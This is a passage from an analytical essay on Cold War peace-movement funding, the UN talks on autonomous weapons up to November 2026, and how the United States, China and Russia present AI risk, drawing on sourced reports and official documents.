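Soviet leaders hoped to gain from the protests. Kvitsinsky, their negotiator on the missiles, later wrote that Moscow had little interest in a compromise because it expected Western peace movements to force the Americans to give in. That explains why the KGB paid so much attention to the marchers, but their fear of the missiles did not depend on the KGB.

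### What the money claims rest on

Three large estimates of Soviet funding have circulated ever since. A State Department official thought that by 1983 the KGB might have put $600 million into the peace campaigns, through Communist parties and the World Peace Council. Lord Chalfont, a former British disarmament minister, put Soviet support for the European movement at £100 million a year. Stanislav Lunev, a defector from Soviet military intelligence, wrote that Moscow had given American groups $1 billion during the Vietnam War, more than it gave the Viet Cong.

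None of the three is much use as a measurement. The State Department official suggested that the money reached new groups that would often have refused it if they had known its source, which makes the claim almost impossible to test. Lunev named no organisation, and he defected in 1992, about twenty years after the events. Another defector, Sergei Tretyakov of the KGB, said that the Soviet Peace Committee had funded and organised European demonstrations against US bases. He also alleged KGB fabrication about nuclear winter, which is a reason to be cautious about the rest of his testimony.

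Investigators who looked at particular countries found much less. Edward O'Malley, head of intelligence at the FBI, testified to Congress in July 1982 that the KGB had secretly passed Soviet party funds to the US Communist Party, and that its officers had asked contacts to help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. But he said the KGB had not "significantly" manipulated the American movement, according to Time's *The KGB*. The FBI was in a good position to know about the money, because Morris and Jack Childs, two brothers who handled Moscow's payments to the party, had been its informants for decades. It may have missed some contacts, but finding Soviet agents was part of its job, so it had little reason to play them down.

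In Britain the best evidence came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who had spied for the British since the 1970s and arrived at the Soviet embassy in London in 1982. MI5 and MI6, the domestic and foreign intelligence services, reported to Margaret Thatcher in 1983. Gordievsky's evidence indicated that neither the KGB nor the embassy had much effective contact with the peace movement. He could see what KGB officers in London actually did, not just what they boasted of. He was less well placed to see what the Soviet party's International Department did through British Communists. His account is easier to believe because Thatcher's government would have welcomed a more damaging one.

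Time reported that West German officials investigated the mass protests of 1981 and found circumstantial evidence, but no proof, of KGB involvement. The officials had no access to East German files, which opened after 1990 and showed that the East German secret police had funded Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers who campaigned against the missiles. The investigators had therefore missed the sponsorship of particular groups, but nothing found since suggests that a foreign service created a movement that brought out hundreds of thousands of people.

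### Accusations against the marchers

The House Committee on Un-American Activities had set the pattern in 1951, when it called the peace campaign "the most dangerous hoax" the international Communist conspiracy had ever devised and compared Moscow to a pickpocket shouting "Stop, thief!" Much of what the committee wrote about who directed the campaign was right, and it took a good deal of this from the Communists' own newspapers. It also listed hundreds of Americans who had sponsored or attended the campaign's meetings, and gave a chapter to the "subversion" of scientists.

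The committee admitted that some of these people had left once they discovered who was in charge, and that organisers might have used other people's names without permission. It offered to print the names of such people in a future report if they wrote in to explain themselves, so anyone wrongly listed could clear their name only by having Congress publish it again.

W. E. B. Du Bois, the historian and civil rights leader, ran a small office in New York that circulated the Stockholm Appeal. The Justice Department demanded that the office register as the agent of a foreign power, and charged Du Bois, at the age of 82, when he refused. A judge acquitted him in November 1951 because the government had not proved that the office was acting for a foreign power.

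Thirty years later Reagan said of the big European demonstrations of 1981 that they were all sponsored by the World Peace Council, which was "bought and paid for by the Soviet Union". The Soviet Union did fund the council, but Reagan was wrong that the council sponsored all the demonstrations. On 11 November 1982 a reporter asked whether he had evidence of foreign involvement in the movement for a nuclear freeze, a popular American proposal that both superpowers stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Reagan replied that there was plenty, and that foreign agents had been sent to help "instigate" and "create" the movement, though he thought the overwhelming majority of its members were sincere.

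He added that journalists had published some of the evidence. One of them was John Barron, whose *Reader's Digest* article *The KGB's Magical War for "Peace"* had appeared shortly before. Barron also acknowledged that most supporters were patriotic and sensible, but he argued that people bent on spreading Communist tyranny had manipulated the movement "to an amazing degree".

In January 1983, after the press had doubted Reagan's claim, an aide, Kenneth deGraffenreid, wrote that O'Malley's testimony did "precisely" support the president, and William Clark, the national security adviser, sent Reagan two pages of extracts. These White House papers are in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). The extracts support part of the claim. O'Malley said that the US Peace Council, the World Peace Council's American branch, had helped to plan the rally of 12 June 1982 in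 New York, but that he would not attribute the turnout of about 500,000 people to the council or the Communist Party. Helping to plan the rally does not show that the council created the movement, and Clark's extracts left out O'Malley's judgement that the manipulation had not been significant.

In March 1983, the FBI concluded that Moscow did not directly control or manipulate the freeze movement. The congressman who released the bureau's report nevertheless told his colleagues that it was evidence of Soviet success. A Washington think tank had used a looser test, arguing that independent groups wanted much the same defence policies as Moscow. By that standard, anyone who opposed the same weapon as the Soviet Union was suspect.

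British ministers were suspicious of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), which wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. Michael Heseltine, defence secretary from January 1983, set up a unit to counter CND and wrote to Conservative candidates in every marginal seat about the politics of its leaders. Cathy Massiter, an MI5 officer, later said that her superiors told her to search the files for information about the leaders' politics and pass it to Heseltine's unit. MI5 had by then stopped classing CND as subversive, but her work on it grew until it filled all her time. *Spying on the CND* (Cutcher, 2016) presents her account alongside police files on the marches. Police expected at most 70,000 people at the October 1983 march, but more than 200,000 came, and officers reported that the vast majority were pacifists with no leaning towards extremist groups.

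Sir John Jones, who later became director general of MI5, wrote in 1977 that senior officials and ministers tended to equate subversion with anything that threatened a government's policies. Andrew quotes the remark in *The threat of subversion* as evidence that Whitehall sometimes defined subversion more broadly than MI5 did.

### How independent groups answered

Most independent groups had kept away from the World Peace Council from the start. In 1950, several Swedish peace organisations told their supporters not to sign the Stockholm Appeal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell refused the council's peace prize in 1957, and the next year CND advised its local branches to stay away from a council conference. Communists at first denounced CND for splitting the peace movement, then joined it when they saw how popular it was.

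The break became formal in 1962. The council invited independent groups to a congress in Moscow and let them criticise Soviet nuclear tests in the hall. When some of them, including members of the British Committee of 100, tried to do the same in Red Square, officials confiscated their banners and threatened to deport them. Forty organisations then decided to form an International Confederation for Disarmament and Peace, with no Soviet members. Moscow tolerated criticism only where the public would not hear it, so a street protest was a much better test of a group's independence than a speech in the hall.

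European Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1980 by the historian E. P. Thompson and others, wanted nuclear weapons removed from both sides of Europe and blamed both blocs for the arms race. In December 1982 Yuri Zhukov, president of the Soviet Peace Committee, wrote to several hundred Western peace groups to attack the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation, which had helped launch the campaign. He accused it of fuelling the Cold War by holding NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, equally responsible. He also accused the organisers of a disarmament conference in Berlin of siding with NATO.

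Thompson went to the council's assembly in Prague in 1983 at the suggestion of Charter 77, a group of Czech dissidents, and spoke about civil liberties. Delegates loudly applauded a speaker who answered that anti-communists had injected the dissident issue into the peace movement. Members of Dialogue, an independent Hungarian peace group, also tried to attend, but police used tear gas on them and deported them. Hungary banned the group the next year.

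In London, CND formed a human chain between the US and Soviet embassies that July. It is unclear whether any of this persuaded the accusers. Three months earlier, Heseltine had told an audience that calculating socialists and communists stood behind CND's talk of peace. But it did matter in Moscow. By the middle of the decade, the Soviet Peace Committee considered the World Peace Council ineffective, and under Gorbachev it preferred to deal with foreign groups directly because the council's name had become a liability.

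### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

The United States also sponsored intellectuals in secret, beginning in response to the peace congresses. In March 1949 some 800 artists and writers met at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel in New York to denounce American warmongering. Sidney Hook, a philosopher and former Communist, took a suite in the same hotel with a few friends and drew much of the publicity. Officials at the Office of Policy Coordination, the CIA's new covert action arm, noticed and tried to raise five million francs, about $16,000, for a rally against the next peace congress, in Paris. They paid the fares of Hook and others without telling them where the money came from, according to the CIA's *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950*.

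The Paris rally disappointed its sponsors because too many of the speakers were neutralists or disliked the United States. The sponsors did better in June 1950 with a conference in West Berlin, budgeted at $50,000. It opened the day after North Korea invaded South Korea, and 15,000 people cheered its closing rally. Michael Josselson, who had turned a loose idea for the conference into a plan, then ran its permanent successor, the Congress for Cultural Freedom, from Paris. By 1960 the Congress had committees in 19 countries and several magazines, the best known of which was *Encounter*, in London.

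The Congress would have passed the test that the World Peace Council failed, because it criticised its sponsor's government. It asked Eisenhower to spare Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom a court had sentenced to death for passing atomic secrets to Moscow, and it protested against segregation in Alabama. Josselson thought such statements did no harm and made the Congress more believable abroad. So a body that criticises both sides may still be secretly funded by one of them. But the CIA wanted the Congress's American branch to keep quiet about Senator Joseph McCarthy, and cut the branch off after it helped to publish a book against him in 1954.

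Many members of the Congress for Cultural Freedom had heard rumours that the CIA funded it and preferred not to ask. In April 1966 the *New York Times* linked the Congress to the CIA, and several eminent people, including Oppenheimer, publicly vouched for its independence. The agency ended its funding that September and the Ford Foundation took over. In February 1967 *Ramparts*, a Californian magazine, exposed the CIA's funding of American students, and other reporters soon found that the foundations used to pass on that money had also funded the Congress. In May Thomas Braden, who had run the programme at the CIA, cheerfully confirmed the story in the *Saturday Evening Post*. Members then had to admit that they had either ignored their suspicions or noticed nothing odd.

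Josselson resigned, and so did Stephen Spender, the poet who co-edited *Encounter*. The famous contributors mostly kept their reputations. People farther from the Congress's Paris headquarters fared worse. Ugandan authorities accused the editor of a magazine connected with the Congress of being a CIA agent and jailed him, and somebody firebombed the house of an editor in Japan. The Congress changed its name, ran out of Ford Foundation money in 1972 and dissolved in 1979.

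In March 1967, a panel appointed by President Lyndon Johnson recommended that no federal agency secretly fund the country's educational or voluntary organisations again. Its members wrote that secret support had made foreigners doubt the independence of private American organisations, and that these doubts reduced the good the organisations could do.

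## What states say and do about autonomous weapons

Delegates who discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva speak openly for their governments, unlike the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which was secretly funded, but it is harder to tell what their statements would oblige those governments to do. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), a record by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, virtually every state that spoke at the April 2018 session said that people must keep control over weapons. Several of those states were developing weapons that need less and less human control. A government can do both without lying if its definition of the weapon to ban leaves out everything it plans to build.

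### The talks and the consensus rule

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework for protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. It has five protocols, the latest from 2003. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has led the talks on autonomous weapons, as Bruun recounts in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. The group is open to every interested state, and UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups can also attend.

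The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, where many other international bodies would vote, so a single objection can block any decision, even on an agenda. Russia used this power on 12 and 13 November 2026, at two routine meetings on mines and unexploded munitions. It refused to approve the agendas unless the others limited observers to a slot at the end of the day, and it wanted any single state to be able to cut that slot short. Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had often used its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that both meetings ended without an agenda. Løvold works for the Lex International Fund, which campaigns for a treaty, but cites UN recordings of the meetings.

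The consensus rule also lets a government support a treaty with little risk of being bound by it. In Geneva, a government that calls for a ban can usually count on another to block it, and then never has to show that it meant what it said. Cold War governments had to add a "joker" clause, one the other side was sure to reject, to be certain of a refusal.

### China's five conditions

China was the first of the three big powers to speak in favour of a treaty. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) supported a legally binding protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. In a new paper in April 2018, China left out that support and described the weapons much more narrowly. A few days later, on 13 April, its delegation nevertheless announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons.

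When campaigners asked about the ban's scope, the Chinese delegates said it would cover the use of autonomous weapons but not their development or production. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots then listed China among 26 states calling for a ban, with a note explaining this limit. The note is good evidence of what China said, because the campaign would have benefited from claiming a nuclear power as a full supporter.

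A ban on use alone would let a state design, test and stockpile the weapon, and would apply only once a war had started, when a government has most reason to break it. This gap predates China's position. The 1925 protocol against gas and germ warfare, which van Kleffens cited against Gromyko's plan, had the same gap. The protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and transfer but has no rule on development or production.

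China set out its position more fully in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- Lethality: it carries a large enough charge, or some other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control during the entire process of carrying out its task.
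- Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that have all five characteristics on its list. Acheson (2022) reported in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, that China insisted the five be taken together. China also wrote that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" these, so the list could grow, and each added condition would make the ban narrower. Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality because it could leave non-lethal weapons out of any agreement.

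Suppose an army has a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. A soldier launches it towards a stretch of road, and its software looks for tanks. When it recognises one, it dives without anyone's approval. This is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, even though the soldier can call it back until the last second.

The munition is lethal, but it is probably not autonomous in China's sense, because the soldier could intervene at any time, even if they never do. It fails the other three conditions because the soldier can stop it, it attacks tanks rather than whatever it meets, and its software stays the same from launch to impact. Failing any one condition would have been enough to exclude it from the ban.

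If the enemy jams the radio link, the button stops working and nobody can recall or control the munition. It still wouldn't count as unacceptable, because it looks only for tanks and doesn't learn. The ban also wouldn't cover a munition built without the button. Such a weapon would fall short of China's standard for acceptable weapons, which requires that people can suspend them at any time, but China would let each country decide its own measures for acceptable weapons.

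It is hard to think of a weapon that meets all five conditions and any army would want. The laws of war already forbid attacks that don't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and commanders have little use for a weapon that can't be stopped and might attack their own troops. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, because its command culture values central control and it is reluctant to give even its own officers much freedom.

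China's military is developing weapons that the ban would permit. On the day China's delegates called for a ban, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. In 2020 a state-owned company showed a truck that could launch dozens of loitering munitions, and in September 2025 the army paraded uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines through Beijing. The parade did not show how much these machines decide for themselves, but in 2011 the Chinese military's own dictionary defined an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which describes the tank-hunting munition well.

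### Russia and the United States

Russia has never said it wants a ban. In 2018 it warned against settling on a hasty definition that might hold back technology, and it joined France, Israel, Britain and the United States in refusing to negotiate any new law. In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, it stopped the expert group from meeting formally. That July it argued that nothing about autonomous weapons justified new restrictions. It also spoke at length about their advantages, saying this balanced "emotional" discussions of the risks. Cuba's delegates replied that nobody goes to a disarmament forum to hear about the benefits of weapons.

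Russia also wants to keep the subject in the CCW, where it has a veto. In Ukraine, it has fired large numbers of Lancet loitering munitions, some of which reportedly lock on to a target by themselves at the end of their flight. Its diplomacy is consistent with its weapons, so it is less open to charges of hypocrisy than China.

The United States prefers non-binding rules on autonomous weapons. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), it asked the expert group to identify characteristics of the weapons instead of negotiating a definition. This approach suits a government that doesn't want a treaty, because a treaty needs a definition, but it also suits one that finds the technology too new to define. In 2022 US delegates argued that non-binding texts had helped develop the laws of war before, citing the Montreux Document, a 2008 statement of good practice on private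 military companies.

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they will train their personnel, test their systems and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. Nobody checks whether the endorsers comply. That August the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's larger numbers. Both were compatible with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Biden administration had revised in January. The directive requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

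The tank-hunting munition with a recall button is a convenient way to compare what the different sides would prohibit.

| Who | What they would ban | The recallable munition |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Weapons with all five characteristics | Permitted |
| Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, 2022 | Lethal weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Probably permitted, since a soldier launches it and can recall it |
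| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018 | Weapons without meaningful human control over identifying, selecting and attacking targets | Probably banned, since nobody approves the target |
| Russia and the United States | Nothing by a new treaty | Permitted if its use obeys the existing laws of war |

The seven European governments also wrote a prohibition that a modern army could easily accept, though they wanted rules for the remaining weapons as well. Governments therefore commonly define prohibited weapons in a way that excludes their own, and China's definition is just unusually permissive.

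### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on weapons aren't legally binding. States vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and about a month later in the full Assembly.

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
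| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the resolutions under President Joe Biden and against them under Trump. China abstained in December 2023, although it had called for a ban on use since 2018 and the resolution mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views.

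The text also became more demanding. In October 2026 the supporters urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding text, which may be one reason why 163 states voted for it when only about 100 support binding rules.

### How the Geneva text shrank

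The expert group met in early September 2026 to finish a report that might become the basis of a treaty. The *Washington Post* later described the last day, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks. For about fifteen hours, in a closed session without UN cameras or campaigners, US and Russian diplomats proposed one change after another, which one participant called death by a thousand paper cuts. The US and Russian delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most others, and the smaller delegations couldn't keep up.

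The United States and Russia removed a requirement that the weapons work "predictably" and "reliably" from the UN text, along with a provision on ethical considerations. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) highlights their removal of a third provision, which required humans to review targets selected by AI before an attack. The Pentagon's own directive contained similar provisions, including reliance on human judgement, but the US government was rewriting it at the time. Trump had ordered a new version in June, due within 90 days, and the government had not published it by late September.

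The CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven states, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, were pressing for a binding protocol. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. After that, most delegations backed the proposal, and the argument moved to the wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the final nights:

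- By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative words in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" stood beside "negotiate" as an alternative.
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft called for a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was.
- Around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft asked states to negotiate an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer settled whether it would be binding.
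- By 3.30 a.m., after more Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The decision of 21 November gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). It gave way on the timetable, but the instrument could still be non-binding. Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. Delegates informally passed on a claim that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This may have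 been true, or it may have been a way of refusing without giving reasons.

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer had urged delegates not to leave empty-handed. They left with a drafting exercise. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate for a treaty. In 2028, any one of the 128 members can still refuse what the exercise produces.

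### Military AI in the Iran war

The deleted rule on reviewing targets mattered because the US military was already using AI to find them. On the first day of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Washington Post* report. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, which would make the chatbot an aid rather than an autonomous weapon. But with nearly 1,000 targets in a day, it is fair to ask how much thought went into each decision, and a definition of autonomous weapons can't answer that.

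The *Post*'s report was useful to governments that wanted to criticise the United States. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese digest drawn partly from the state news agency Xinhua, appeared the next day with a headline about the United States and Russia weakening safety clauses. It reported the deletions and the ten lawyers on each side accurately, and repeated an analysis that the two countries wanted to write the world's rules on AI weapons themselves rather than leave them to the UN. It didn't mention China's own proposals, so readers couldn't learn from it that China's test for banning a weapon doesn't include whether a human reviews the targets.

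The digest is a mild example of information competition. Its editors relied on an American newspaper and invented nothing, but they shaped the story by choosing what to include. They blamed Russia, China's partner, as much as the United States, and left out the targeting in Iran, which would have been more damaging to Washington. One article can't establish a policy, but this one doesn't fit well with the idea that Chinese media use every opportunity to criticize Washington.

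Russia was less able to exploit the subject. It had helped delete the safeguards, and had for years defended the advantages of autonomous weapons and dismissed worries about them as emotional. A Russian diplomat who condemned American targeting software on principle would have contradicted the Russian delegation in Geneva.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon is a similar case inside the United States. The company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to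 one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's worry has some basis, since no army wants a supplier that might change a system in the middle of a war. But Anthropic's stand is better evidence of sincerity than most of what delegates say in Geneva, because it put government business at risk. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have published a statement of principles. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a reputation for caution also attracts some customers and employees. The Pentagon rejected a written limit on autonomous weapons proposed by its own supplier, just as American diplomats rejected limits proposed by other states, while officials continued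 to say that humans were in charge.

### Smaller states and campaigners

Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in May 2013. By the April 2018 session, 26 states had done so, and most of them, including Cuba, Egypt, Ghana and the Holy See, had no prospect of leading in this technology. In 2022 Pakistan, which had experienced years of American drone strikes on its territory, warned that the weapons would make it easier to start wars and carry out extrajudicial killings. Iraq feared an arms race whose effects would last for generations, and Nigeria objected to algorithms choosing which civilians die.

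Pakistan, Cuba and the other states that support a ban on autonomous weapons would gain from one, because it would mostly take weapons from their stronger neighbours. The Soviet Union was in the same position in 1946, when Gromyko proposed abolishing the atomic bomb. Unlike the Soviet Union, these states are not, as far as anybody knows, trying to keep inspectors away from a secret programme. A ban would also protect people in countries that have no part in the negotiations.

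Belgium was on the campaign's 2018 list of about a dozen states that opposed new law, even though 116 scientists had signed an open letter a few months earlier urging it to support a ban. In 2026 it was one of the seven states leading the push for a binding protocol, and its diplomats warned that failure would weaken confidence in the CCW. Belgium belongs to NATO and has access to advanced weapons, so its change of position is harder to explain by national advantage than Cuba's consistent position is.

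Campaign groups also have an interest in showing that many states agree with them, because it helps them attract supporters and donors. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a figure that Jurist describes more loosely, as the number of states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, published a survey in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. Few people oppose control in the abstract, so the survey is weak evidence of how respondents would choose if a treaty put their own army at a disadvantage.

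The campaigners also attack the blocking states' motives. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute said in November that these states were acting "in the interests of tech bosses and arms profiteers". This may be partly right, but it doesn't answer Russia's argument that existing law is sufficient. The better answer is that existing law doesn't specify how much a human has to do before a machine attacks. Governments that thought it did would have had less reason to delete the sentence about reviewing targets.

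Some of them now want to leave the CCW. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process like the one that produced the 1997 treaty against landmines. Such a process would not need Russian or American consent, but neither country would sign the resulting treaty. Russia, the United States and China have not joined the landmine treaty.

### Propaganda or hedging

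Critics can read China's position as propaganda. On this reading, Beijing wants credit for supporting a ban but has defined the banned weapon so that it will never have to give one up. Kania suggested that China may have meant to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue. She pointed to the Chinese military's doctrine of "legal warfare", which means using law to constrain an opponent and justify oneself. China's choice of forum also fits the critics' reading. Its *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW the most appropriate place for the talks and supports decisions by consensus, which lets Russia or the United States block any ban there.

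The other reading is that China is hedging, as states commonly do when they don't know what a technology will be able to do or who will lead in it. A hedging government avoids broad promises and keeps its programmes going in case its rivals continue theirs. Hedging explains why Washington avoided a definition, why the Europeans wrote a prohibition they could accept and why China left development out of its ban. It also fits China's record in arms control, which includes some treaties that constrained it, such as the protocol on blinding lasers, which China joined after one of its companies had put such a weapon on sale.

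Both readings predict a narrow definition, so the narrowness of China's doesn't show which is right. A state that was only unsure should be willing to revise its terms as it learns more. China listed almost the same five characteristics in 2018 and 2022, and defended all of them when Canada questioned one. But it also added the class of acceptable weapons and said people must be able to suspend them at any time, which is more than Russia has offered. The five characteristics look like a position written for an audience, but the additions look more like the work of officials who expect to need rules for their own army.

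A delegation's behaviour in closed sessions is better evidence of its position than its public statements. The United States and Russia weakened the text in closed sessions, with no audience to impress, so their objections to binding rules were almost certainly real. The published accounts of those sessions hardly mention China. China would have had good reason to publicise any objection it made when others deleted the requirement for human review. If its delegates stayed silent, they passed up a chance to defend the human control that China says it wants.

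## What the United States, China and Russia say about AI risk

Readers can compare a government's speeches about autonomous weapons with what its diplomats did to the draft in Geneva, but no such draft exists for AI in general. Governments have issued declarations, strategies and speeches about AI's dangers, most of which commit them to very little. It is still useful to ask what each statement would require its government to give up and whose activities it would limit.

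On 1 November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. Russia did not take part. The declaration set no limits and left every country to make its own policy, so a government could sign it without believing the warning. The signatures show only that the United States and China were willing to express concern publicly, not that either government was concerned.

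### China: safety and an end to chip controls

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative to a forum of China's trade and investment partners in Beijing. China asked governments to test AI systems according to how dangerous they are, and to keep them under human control and away from terrorists. It also declared that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or social system. A day after the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips, China used the initiative to oppose "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

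The initiative's request for testing and human control would apply to every developer, including Chinese ones, but China attached no method or deadline to it. The clause about supply chains is more specific: it applies mainly to American export policy, and anyone could tell whether Washington had complied.

The vague part of China's message may still be sincere, because Chinese officials also write about AI's dangers for readers at home, where they have less to gain from impressing foreigners. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, which takes time and money, though the rules are largely about political content. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a framework whose list of risks includes an AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from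 humans. More recently, the Associated Press reported that the head of the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for counterintelligence, had called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so he may have been thinking of leaks and foreign agents as much as of AI escaping human control.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi proposed it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. China would have to pay for offices and staff but would gain influence over the agenda and the goodwill of poorer countries, many of which want access to AI more than limits on it. The proposal covers shared standards and training but includes almost no enforcement,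 so joining would not restrict the United States much. Washington was almost certain to refuse anyway, because three days before Li spoke the Trump administration had told officials, in a published action plan, to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

Chinese officials and scholars also describe AI safety as a global public good, according to *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), an article by a researcher at Tsinghua University. In economics, a public good is something like a lighthouse, which helps every passing ship, whether or not its owner helped pay for it. If safety research works the same way, a country that withholds it harms everyone, and Chinese laboratories have a good claim to see American findings. But public goods also tend to be underfunded, because people prefer to let somebody else pay. The usual remedy is to make contributions compulsory,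 which China has not proposed for AI safety, either for itself or for other countries.

In his July 2026 speech, Xi repeated the pattern of 2023, calling for global governance while objecting to "overstretching" national security. He has also presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Open models are useful to countries that can't afford American ones, and they take business from American companies. They also make misuse harder to prevent, since a developer can't recall a model once others have copied it. China would lose a good deal from a limit on open releases, and its proposals to other governments don't include one.

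### The United States: from safety institutes to "hoax"

In the week of the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden ordered companies developing the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The order burdened American firms and didn't apply to Chinese ones, so it was a better sign of sincerity than the summit's declaration. Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute to study and test advanced models. She also argued in London that "existential" should cover existing harms, such as an old person losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

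Biden's officials discussed safety mainly with allies. In November 2024, in San Francisco, they hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, without China. They also kept tightening restrictions on chip exports to China. The United States and China cooperated more at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's nonbinding General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024.

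On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement, which China signed. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that September that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally.

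The Trump administration kept some risk arguments and dropped those that would have limited American companies. Vance warned other countries against relying on AI from authoritarian governments. The 2025 action plan ordered tests of Chinese models for Communist Party censorship, and of advanced models for whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had offered the UN an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. A government can also gain by dismissing a danger, because its companies then avoid limits, and Trump would have had that motive whether or not the danger was real.

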